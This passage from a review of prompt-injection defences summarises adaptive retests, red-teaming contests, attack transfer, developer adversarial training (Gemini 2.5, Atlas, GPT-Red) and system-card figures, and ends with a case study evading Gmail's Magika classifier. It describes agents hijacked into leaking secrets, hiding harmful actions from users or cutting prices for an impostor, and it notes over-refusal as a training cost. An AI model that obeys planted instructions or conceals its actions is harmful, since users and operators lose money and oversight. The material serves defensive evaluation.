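The training cut the static rate to a seventh of its previous value but lowered the adaptive rate by only four percentage points. An operator who saw only the static results would have thought the agent was much safer than it was.

Nasr and colleagues compare these defences with early image defences whose developers trained on weak or precomputed attacks. In their view, adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when the developer searches for new attacks during training, as the min-max formula requires. The retest therefore refutes the claims made for these three defences, but it doesn't test adversarial training that includes this search.

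The other nine did little better. Against two prompting defences, static attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while adaptive attacks had rates above 95%. Three of the four filters let more than 90% of attacks through, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. MELON runs the agent a second time with a hidden dummy task and compares the two runs. The search succeeded against it in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and in 95% when the attacker did.

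The attack success rate also depended on the underlying model. Attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded in 75% of cases with no added defence and in 47% with one of the prompting defences. The headline figure of more than 90% comes mostly from models that were easier to attack.

Human participants found attacks that the automated search missed. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search, which would probably have done better with several fresh starts. Three participants attempted all 29 combinations; the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored below the search.

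### Public competitions

Larger contests have tested models without added defences. The company Gray Swan AI ran a red-teaming competition in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every scenario. Anthropic's Claude models were the most robust.

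About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The report also gives an average success rate of 12.7%, apparently calculated per user session instead of per attempt. By that measure, indirect attacks, which arrive in material the agent reads, succeeded 27.1% of the time, and direct attacks by the user succeeded 5.7% of the time.

The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and most models failed in nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 attacks. These attacks had already worked on some model, so an attacker starting from nothing would need more attempts.

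In a second contest, which covered only prompt injection, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The models ran as agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user.

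Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of attempts. They succeeded in 1.0% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% against Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest rate of the 13 models. Developers have since released newer models.

These figures are lower because an attack counts only if the model's reply also hides it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the concealment check in about half of those. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate of harmful actions works out to about 2%. These higher rates are more relevant to an operator who cares about money leaving an account, whether or not the user notices.

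The average success rate across attempts also doesn't show where a model is weak. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 320 for each of the 37 scenarios counted. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, at least one attack would have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios. Attacks succeeded in only 13 of them (35%), so the weaknesses were probably concentrated in certain tasks, although uneven effort by the participants could explain part of the difference. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 37 scenarios.

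Attacks on most models kept succeeding at a fairly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of them. For a few models, including a version of Meta-SecAlign, the success rate rose after several thousand attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest this happened because participants had found strategies they could reuse.

### Attacks that transfer

An attacker who can't practise on the target model can develop attacks on another model and reuse them. Dziemian and colleagues tested this by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Success rates varied with the model the attack had originally worked on. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded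 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Zou and colleagues saw the same tendency a year earlier. Participants in both contests could reuse a successful idea on other models, which may exaggerate the effect. Still, a developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will learn very little. Some attacks also worked widely. One template, with minor changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

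### Is the attacker too strong?

An operator could object that these tests are unfair to the defence. A real attacker has to pay for attempts and seldom sees the user's conversation, whereas participants in the second contest saw it in full. The organisers of that contest also had vendors switch off their filters, and describe the reported rates as an upper bound on how often an agent fails within a single turn. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), which presents an automated attacker of this kind, acknowledges that a real attacker rarely knows the target's set-up and risks being caught with every failed attempt.

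Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They assume, as is usual, that the attacker knows the system, and they also allow plenty of computing power. A defence may legitimately rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues don't regard a defence as secure in that sense if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can defeat it in 24 hours.

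This reply is convincing when a developer has claimed that attacks fail. An operator who already knows that some attacks will succeed needs to know how much more effort the defence demands of an attacker. The retests help here too, because the attackers' resources were far from unlimited. Half of the successful searches against Meta-SecAlign needed no more than 37 attempts. An attacker who can open an account with the same product, or download the same model, can make that many attempts in private and send the victim only the one that worked.

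The complaint about testing defences individually has more force. Nasr and colleagues say their attacks still got through when they combined several safeguards, but one combination helped in their own results. Putting the PIGuard filter in front of Meta-SecAlign reduced the search's success rate from 96% to 64% and raised the median number of attempts from 37 to 93. However, it also sharply reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, from 73% to 38%. When they added a prompting defence to Meta-SecAlign instead, the attack success rate was 99%.

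The retest also left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text. In most of the retest's scenarios, an attack on such a system can't succeed because the text can't change the plan. These systems suit only a limited range of tasks, but they are system-level safeguards, so "12 defences broken" doesn't cover every safeguard of that kind. Nasr and colleagues also accept that filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

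Testing has started to move towards complete products. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the prompt-injection contest is now held repeatedly, with rounds up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents in their production set-ups.

### Does the pattern hold in 2026?

Yin and colleagues tested the PISmith attack on eight defences and concluded that none could both resist adaptive attacks and remain highly useful. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran PISmith against an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, which has become a standard target, and the attack succeeded in 95.1% of cases with ten attempts each. The ten attempts exclude the attacker's earlier practice on other tasks, which came to about 15,000 attempts based on the stated settings.

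*Claudini* (2026) reports that attack algorithms devised by AI agents reached a 100% success rate against Meta-SecAlign-70B, compared with 82% for the best existing algorithm after careful tuning. The agents had developed their algorithms on other models and for a different goal. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) found a narrower weakness using fixed attacks. The same model blocked every injection that called for immediate action, but 11.8% succeeded when the planted instruction waited for the user's next message. By then the instruction was part of the conversation history, which Meta-SecAlign's training didn't cover. According to *Learning to Inject* (2026), attacks found by reinforcement learning will fall outside any fixed training set.

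Newer defences that train on stronger attacks have done much better. SecPO, published in October 2026, changes two things about Meta-SecAlign's training. It replaces the fixed attacks with ones found by search, using 240 attempts per example against the latest version of the model. It also changes the loss. Meta-SecAlign's loss keeps the new model close to the original model's behaviour on attacked inputs, where the original often obeys the attacker. SecPO refers to the original's behaviour on the clean input instead:

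$$L = \ln\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,(G - G_0)}\right), \qquad G = \ln\frac{P(\text{serve} \mid \text{attacked})}{P(\text{obey} \mid \text{attacked})}, \qquad G_0 = \ln\frac{P_0(\text{serve} \mid \text{clean})}{P_0(\text{obey} \mid \text{clean})}.$$

Here "serve" is a response that serves the user and "obey" is one that obeys the attacker. P and P₀ are the probabilities that the new and original models assign to these responses. G measures how strongly the new model favours "serve" over "obey" under attack, and G₀ measures how strongly the original model does so on the clean input. The loss falls as G rises above G₀, and β, set to 0.1, controls how much the difference counts. Where an injection swayed the original model, this loss is larger than Meta-SecAlign's, so training pushes harder on those examples.

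Chen and colleagues measured the two changes separately on 1,024 text tasks. The table gives the success rate of a search like that of Nasr and colleagues, with up to 800 attempts per task:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign (fixed attacks, old loss) | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| Searched attacks, old loss | 29.2% | 60.9% |
| Searched attacks, new loss (SecPO) | 12.3% | 13.3% |

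The developers searched for attacks only against the Llama model and reused the resulting collection to train Qwen. The low rate in the last column is therefore some evidence against the rule that developers must search for new attacks during training. A fixed collection can apparently work if its attacks are strong and the loss suits the purpose.

On the same 80 AgentDojo cases Nasr and colleagues used, the search broke the SecPO-trained Qwen agent in 7 cases, compared with 63 for Meta-SecAlign and 65 for the untrained model. The true attack success rate against the SecPO-trained agent on such cases could be anywhere from about 4% to 17%. The agent completed 90.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, slightly more than before training. The mean cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90, which would deter a casual attacker but hardly one who expects to empty a bank account.

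*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar improvement. Adaptive attacks succeeded 50.0% of the time against an agent trained only on static attacks. Training on red-team attacks lowered that rate to 17.5%. The full method, which also teaches the agent to reason about whether an action serves the user's task, lowered it to 7.5%.

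Both sets of results come from the defences' own developers, as did the near-zero rates for the earlier defences. SecPO's test deserves more trust than most because the attack was demanding and Sitawarin, who built its original version, also worked on SecPO. But all the attacks were automated, and human attackers had outperformed the search before. The model also depends on the surrounding software to mark which text is untrusted. Chen and colleagues say that stronger attacks may defeat it.

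### What success and failure prove

A high attack success rate in adaptive tests refutes a claim that attacks of that kind rarely work. It doesn't measure how often the defence fails in real use or show that the defence is worthless.

A failed attack, even an adaptive one, proves much less than a successful one. Chen and colleagues tested a model trained with SecOPD, the method that He and colleagues compared with PIPETTE. PISmith broke the model in 9.0% of cases with ten attempts each, while the search broke it in 86.7% with up to 800 attempts. The larger budget may explain part of the difference, but someone who had run only PISmith would have called the model fairly robust.

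Even a good adaptive search can miss a weakness. Damianakis and Psounis cite tests in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general search of 150 attempts per scenario in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker had to use one particular technique, the model held out in only 36%. The restricted attacker did better because the general search hadn't explored that technique thoroughly.

Most attempts fail even when a system is vulnerable. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a study of 20 public collections of attacks, found that only about 2% of the distinct submissions to two contests had succeeded. Common agent benchmarks cover only some of the known techniques, and attackers in one of those contests favoured techniques that the benchmarks include too rarely. Chance also affects the results. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, so a single failed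 run doesn't show that the same text will fail next time.

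## Developers' reports on adversarially trained AI agents

Retests and contests measure how a finished model fails, but outsiders depend mostly on the developer's own account to learn how it was trained. Google and OpenAI have described the adversarial training of their agents in some detail. OpenAI and Anthropic publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports released with new models.

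### Google's training of Gemini 2.5

In May 2025, Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind described how they had prepared Gemini 2.5 for prompt injection. They built the training data in three steps:

1. **Varied scenarios.** They generated a large set of realistic conversations in which an agent uses tools such as email, calendars and document summaries. The conversations contain simulated secrets, such as a passport number.
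2. **Strong attacks.** Three automated attackers searched for planted text that makes the agent leak the secret. Two of them, TAP and Actor-Critic, use language models to write and refine ordinary prose. The third, Beam Search, adds random fragments and keeps those that make a leak more likely. A fourth program took the successful attacks as examples and wrote thousands more.
3. **Corrected responses.** For each successful attack, the team ran the model again with a warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. They kept the responses in which the attack failed. A filter then removed any response that did not fit the user's original request.

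Each training example pairs an attacked conversation with its corrected response, so the model learns to respond as if it had received the warning. Google also used reinforcement learning, which needs no corrected responses.

The test was demanding for the attacker because a single planted text had to work in many conversations the attacker had never seen, and it had to make the agent call the right tool with the right secret. The score is the share of test conversations in which the best text succeeded. The attacker therefore made only one attempt per test conversation, but had practised on the model beforehand, which cost less than $10 for Gemini 2.0 without defences.

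Google trained the model on attacks that misuse the email tool and kept the calendar tool for testing. The table compares the Flash versions of both models, without external defences, when the secret was a passport number:

| Tool and attack | ASR, Gemini 2.0 | ASR, Gemini 2.5 | Practice queries to Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 2,160 |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 1,560 |
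| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 12,519 |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% | 2,160 |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% | 12,480 |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% | no success |

Shi and colleagues give the average reduction as about 47%, by which they mean percentage points. The average attack success rate fell from 89.4% to 42.1%, a relative drop of slightly more than half. But an attacker will use the best attack, and TAP still succeeded in 53.6% of the email conversations and 94.6% of the calendar conversations, with fewer practice queries than it had needed against Gemini 2.0.

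The 0% for Beam Search may also overstate the model's robustness. In earlier experiments on Gemini 2.0, the team compared attacks tuned against a defence with attacks tuned against the undefended model and then reused against the defence. The reused attacks did better in 8 of 24 combinations. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences make it harder to search for attacks without making the model much more robust, as happened with many early image defences. Testing attacks reused from another model would have helped check the 0% result.

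The table compares two generations of Gemini, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Gemini 2.5 is also more capable, and Shi and colleagues think this probably offset some of the improvement. They found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, since an injection is an instruction too.

### Old attacks and an added warning

Before running the adaptive attacks, Shi and colleagues replayed 1,799 prompts with injections tuned against Gemini 2.0, involving five tools that were absent from the training data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The team writes that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped there. Some of the drop may not come from the training, because text tuned to one model often works less well on another.

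When they then put the warning back in the prompt, TAP's success rate in the calendar test fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, TAP had succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0, which had no adversarial training against these attacks, so the warning accounts for most of the improvement. This is a little surprising, because the corrected responses in the training data came from a model that had received such a warning. Training evidently reproduced only part of the warning's effect, at least for a tool that wasn't attacked in the training data.

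However, the warning tells the agent not to expose private information, and users sometimes want it to share that information, such as when someone booking a flight asks it to send a passport number to the airline. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the warning may be hard to use in a product for this reason. They tested the combination in one scenario and treat adversarial training as one layer of defense among several.

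Google has since released newer Gemini models, so the percentages are out of date. The method is still informative because OpenAI's later work uses the same basic parts on a much larger scale.

### OpenAI's loop for the Atlas browser

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. Its agent looks at pages and clicks and types on the user's behalf, often while the user is logged in to email or a bank. In December 2025, OpenAI sent all Atlas users a newly trained agent after its automated attacker had found a new class of prompt injections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the process behind the update:

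1. **Find attacks.** OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retry several times before it commits to a final version.
2. **Retrain the agent.** OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the best attacker and gives priority to attacks that currently succeed.
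3. **Improve the outer safeguards.** Engineers study the successful attacks for weaknesses in monitoring, in the safety instructions the agent receives, and in other system-level safeguards.
4. **Add attacks from outside.** When OpenAI sees new techniques in use against its products, it imitates them and puts them through the same process.

Unlike outsiders, the internal attacker sees the agent's private reasoning, and OpenAI hopes that this will let it find weaknesses before others do. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Some attacks ran for tens or even hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that OpenAI hadn't seen in its human red-teaming or in outside reports.

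OpenAI gives no attack success rate for the agent before or after the update. Its account is good evidence that the company retrains a deployed product on fresh attacks, but operators can't use it to determine how much safer the product became. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Users can reduce the damage a successful injection can do by following OpenAI's advice to stay logged out of websites when a task allows it, read confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad instructions such as asking the agent to do whatever an inbox requires.

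### Self-play in GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the much larger attacker that OpenAI presented in July 2026. The researchers started from GPT-5.5 and used roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the whole reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. They call this training run the largest documented for safety.

GPT-Red learns by self-play, which means that attacker and defenders train against each other at the same time. A round goes like this:

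1. The program chooses an ordinary agent task, one defender model, a place where untrusted text enters the task, and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking a simulated password.
2. GPT-Red writes candidate attacks, tries them on the defender, studies the results and submits one.
3. Automatic checks look for violations of the attacker's limits. An invalid attack earns zero.
4. The defender resumes its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if it reaches its goal, and the defender earns one if it ignores the attack and finishes the user's task.
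5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The limits in the third step keep the attacks realistic. GPT-Red can change a single tool response or some ordinary files, such as a downloaded market report. It cannot change privileged files, such as the one containing a user's standing instructions for the agent. Sometimes the attack must also fit a given format or length. Without these limits, GPT-Red could earn rewards by altering things that no outsider can reach, and the defender would train against unrealistic attacks. However, GPT-Red is stronger than most real attackers in that it can query the defender repeatedly and often has access to the probability of each word in the defender's response.

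### Why OpenAI uses many defenders

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack. Wallace and colleagues therefore train GPT-Red against a varied group of models, including several that are hard to break in different ways. In one test, they trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and then replayed the attacks found for each model on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had exploited weaknesses specific to each defender. This fits the PIPETTE result that thousands of repetitive attacks add little to an agent's training.

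Wallace and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with a smaller GPT-5 model. They trained it against a fixed attacker, against a fixed attacker that could test its drafts on the defender, and against an attacker that learned by self-play. Self-play gave the fastest improvement and the most robust final model, measured on direct attacks held out of training. This is better evidence for the method than any comparison between product generations, because the rest of the training stayed the same.

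GPT-Red is a strong attacker in scenarios it never trained on. In scenarios from the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, with GPT-5.1 as the defender, it succeeded more often than the human participants had. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not generate.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, setting prices and taking orders over Slack. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. To get the price cut, GPT-Red posed as an administrator. A check outside the model on whether the account belonged to an administrator would probably have stopped this attack, even if the model was fooled.

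### What GPT-5.6 gained

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It ranked a set of attacks by how often they succeeded, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. It also withheld one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding. Wallace and colleagues report four main results:

- On the stronger attacks and the withheld datasets, GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks on every set and 89% on the best.
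- In a held-out exercise with the contest's scenarios, GPT-Red attacked the model directly. Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded, on average, with no system-level safeguards in place.
- When OpenAI replayed the contest participants' own attacks, none succeeded, once a person had corrected one grading error.
- On "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, in which hostile text imitates the model's own reasoning, robustness was 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

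The failure rates of under 4% in the exercise and up to 50% on the held-out attacks are compatible. The held-out attacks include many that OpenAI selected because they succeed often, while the exercise's rate is an average over every attempt. Wallace and colleagues also attribute some of the failures to mislabelled and ambiguous test cases, so even a perfect model would sometimes score below 100%.

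The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% needs the most caution. GPT-5.1 is several versions older than GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had been training on attacks from GPT-Red's forerunners since GPT-5.2, so the rise reflects several rounds of work. GPT-Red also found this class of attack itself and generated the test cases. The result shows that the process can repair a severe weakness after finding it, which is valuable, but it is much weaker evidence about weaknesses that GPT-Red doesn't find. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks spread over several turns, and jailbreaks.

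OpenAI held out tasks, areas and the strongest attacks from training, but the same attacker supplied most of the training and test material. The replayed human attacks came from a different source, but they were static and from 2025.

### OpenAI's system cards

In August 2026, OpenAI added prompt-injection results to the GPT-5.6 system card. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded against the Sol version in an average of about 0.05% of attempts. Indirect attacks succeeded in an average of 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

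OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of direct prompt injection attempts and 99.79% of indirect ones. Sol resisted 96.23% of indirect attempts. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models pass almost every case in them.

The card also includes an external test by Gray Swan, which used 1,810 selected attacks from its public contests in early 2026, covering coding, tool use and computer use. The measure this time was the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts per scenario. It was 8.5% for Astra, with safeguards enabled, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

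To compare the two tests, the 15-attempt rate has to become a rate per attempt. If s is the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts with equal chances, the rate per attempt is

$$q = 1 - (1-s)^{1/15}.$$

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own test, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% | 18-fold |
| Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | 3.2-fold |
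| Gray Swan, converted to one attempt | 2.1% | 0.6% | 3.5-fold |

By this rough conversion, Sol did better on Gray Swan's test than on OpenAI's, and Astra did worse. Astra's improvement over Sol was about five times larger on OpenAI's test, and one likely reason is that Astra had trained against the OpenAI attacker used in that test. The tests also differ in their scenarios and safeguards, and the conversion is too low if some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Even so, an operator should expect Astra's real advantage over Sol to be closer to Gray Swan's figure than to the 18-fold figure from OpenAI's test.

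A model that withstands replayed contest attacks may still fail against newer ones. GPT-5.6 withstood all the human attacks from the 2025 contest, but Gray Swan found that attacks from the 2026 contests had a 27.0% chance of breaking Sol within 15 attempts. Google saw the same pattern with Gemini 2.5, which resisted most old attacks but failed against new ones.

### Anthropic's system cards

Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic as another developer that uses reinforcement learning for adversarial training. Anthropic's cards report results separately for each kind of agent. VentureBeat reports from the February 2026 card that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The blog SuperAlign identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen. The same model withstood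 all 200 attempts, with or without safeguards, when it was a coding agent with only terminal tools.

A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, but 200 attempts still failed in about a fifth of cases, so the computer-use agent's weaknesses were concentrated in certain scenarios, as Claude Opus 4.5's probably were in the contest. The success rates after 200 attempts, without and with safeguards, exactly match 11 and 8 out of 14. If the test had only 14 scenarios, the safeguards made a difference in three, which could easily be chance.

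Later Claude models did much better in outside tests. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on 19 scenarios. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the model's system card, reports that attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, compared with about 18% for Opus 4.6, and that the rate was still near zero at 100 attempts. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark.

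For coding agents, Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) gives 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The older Opus 4.6 had scored 0%, so the newer test was presumably harder, and the three figures don't form a trend. Developers keep replacing tests that their models have mastered, which keeps the tests useful but makes progress hard to follow across several cards.

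Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. It also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings. The newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that they are the same model with safeguards that differ mainly in biology and cybersecurity. An injection rate measured without safeguards would therefore apply to both, but a rate measured with them might not.

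### The cost to ordinary use

Adversarial training can make an agent less useful in two ways. Training against jailbreaks can lead to over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests because they resemble forbidden ones. Training against injections can make an agent ignore instructions it should follow, such as the steps in a colleague's email that the user has asked it to carry out.

Google's evidence that Gemini 2.5 stayed useful after adversarial training is its score of 1392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people compare chatbots' answers. Other leading models had similar scores at the time. Shi and colleagues conclude that a developer who makes the effort can train a model adversarially without noticeable harm to its other abilities. The score makes a large loss of general ability unlikely, but Gemini 2.5 might have scored higher without the training. The score also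 mostly reflects conversation, so it is weak evidence about whether the agent still completes tasks with tools.

Both companies took sensible steps to limit the damage from adversarial training. Google's model generates its own corrected responses, so the training changes its usual behaviour as little as possible. OpenAI adds attacks to ordinary tasks it already uses in training and rewards the defender for completing them. Wallace and colleagues say they measure over-refusal, but their main results all concern robustness.

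OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and also refused fewer harmless ones. Better overall training could produce both improvements, so this doesn't prove that adversarial training had no drawbacks. Any drawbacks may also affect some users more than others. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse more when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk, so a harmless user flagged by mistake will be refused more often than the average suggests.

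In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. It also refused malicious coding requests related to cybersecurity much more reliably, but it refused more legitimate ones too. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics.

Opus 5.5 was at least as robust to prompt injections as Opus 5 on every reported test. Among the models Anthropic compared as agents, it also helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often. A developer can therefore improve an agent's robustness to injections without making it refuse users more often, and a low refusal rate is not evidence that an agent is easy to hijack.

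Safeguards outside the model also have drawbacks. Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin for Opus 5.5's jailbreak filters while it works on reducing false alarms. Confirmation requests interrupt the user. In OpenAI's workplace tests, which used difficult tasks instead of injections, instructions on when to ask for confirmation cut Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. These tests don't show how much confirmations help during an attack, so they don't establish that a better-trained agent can do without them.

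None of these results compares a production agent with an otherwise identical copy trained without adversarial training. Researchers have made that comparison with smaller open models. PIPETTE reports effects ranging from a severe loss of completed tasks to a slight gain, depending on the training method. This variation is a reason to ask a vendor for the measured effect on task completion.

### When the developer sets its own test

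Google and OpenAI each built an attacker, trained the defence on its attacks and then used the same attacker to measure the result. This arrangement lets the developer attack an unreleased model millions of times, watch its private reasoning and test without endangering users. It also biases the result in the model's favour, because the model was trained against the attacker used to test it.

Developers' bias toward favorable results makes their bad results more believable than their good ones. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that started from TAP, and TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time with an unfamiliar tool. Google had no reason to exaggerate that number, and an outsider with a better attack could only have raised it. A reported failure rate of 0.21% is less believable, because a better attacker could raise it and the developer may not have had one.

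In OpenAI's own testing, GPT-5.6 Sol gave in to 3.77% of indirect attempts on the standard test. For the Astra card, OpenAI built a new test in which an agent on a browsing task comes across a simulated message board with posts urging it to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol followed these instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test to provoke this behaviour and revised it repeatedly, so 52% is not a typical failure rate. But the result does show that Sol had a weakness that training against GPT-Red's attacks hadn't removed.

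A developer can reduce the bias by keeping some attackers out of training, as OpenAI does in its jailbreak tests for Astra. In one test, half of the fixed prompts come from an attacker model that contributed nothing to the training data. A second test uses held-out attackers that adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt within the budget. OpenAI reports improvements over earlier models on both tests. The same design would make its injection results more convincing.

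Outside evaluators have contributed attacks that the developer didn't write and success rates for repeated attempts. Their contests also allow comparisons between companies, which developers' private tests don't. Gray Swan's 8.5% for Astra is more useful to an operator than OpenAI's 0.21% because it is based on outside attacks and covers repeated attempts. But the test is static. Its 1,810 attacks come from contests held months before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to Astra. An attacker who can practise on the model would probably succeed more often.

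The developer also decides which outside results to include in its system card and how to present them. The 8.5% in the Astra card is an average over all scenarios, but the rate for unauthorised transactions would matter more to an operator whose agent handles payments.

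## Case studies of classifiers in production

A classifier in a product is usually one part of a larger system, so an attack that fools it may still be stopped at a later step. Unlike benchmarks, case studies can follow an attack through those steps. Two of the cases here tested products in use: Gmail's malware scanning and the sign recognition in four cars. The others tested research detectors on real malware or used a bank's own records.

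### A file-type model inside Gmail

Gmail checks attachments in stages. A fast scanner looks for known malicious code. Other software then identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type, because running every advanced scanner on every file would be too slow and expensive. One program that identifies file types is Magika, a neural network that Google has also released to the public. It reads 512 bytes from each of the beginning, middle and end of a file, or 1,536 bytes in total.

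In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked the file-type classifier Magika with the Gmail team's permission. If Magika mistakes a PDF for another type, the file can go to the wrong scanner, so the attacker doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner. The public and production versions had the same weights, so the researchers could use gradients to prepare their attacks on their own copy.

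The first attack on Magika ignored whether the altered files still worked, and changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of 1,130 files. The second attack changed only bytes that don't affect how a file works, such as comments. For seven common formats, 13 bytes were enough in 90% of cases, and with no limit on the number of bytes the attack always succeeded.

Finally, the researchers sent a modified malicious PDF through Gmail to their own second account, and Gmail delivered it. This was a single demonstration, and nobody measured how much malware Gmail would have let through. The 90% figure is only how often Magika was wrong. Other parts of Gmail also limited the attack. The researchers had to pick malware that popular antivirus scanners missed. They also had to leave off the .pdf extension, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that extension to its PDF scanner,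 whatever Magika's answer. Ubuntu still opened the file correctly, but other systems might not.

### Why Google chose a secret key

The obvious first step was to stop using the public weights. Without them, an attacker has to train substitute models on similar data and hope that what fools them also fools Gmail's private model. When the private model differed only in its random starting point, the success rate of attacks that changed ten bytes fell from 90% to 35%. But an attacker who trained several substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them reversed most of that drop. Changing the network's design or the parts of the file it reads also helped only until the attacker trained enough substitutes.

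Nasr and colleagues then tried adversarial training, with attacks that changed up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% to 97% with a 10-byte limit and to below 90% with a 15-byte limit. Attacks within the training limit became less effective, but larger ones still succeeded almost every time. The researchers dropped the method because even a small loss of accuracy affects millions of users, and because an attacker could adversarially train the substitutes too.

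Their experiment generated the training attacks against the public model instead of the model being trained, so it wasn't a full test of adversarial training. The full method might have produced a more robust model, though probably not a more accurate one.

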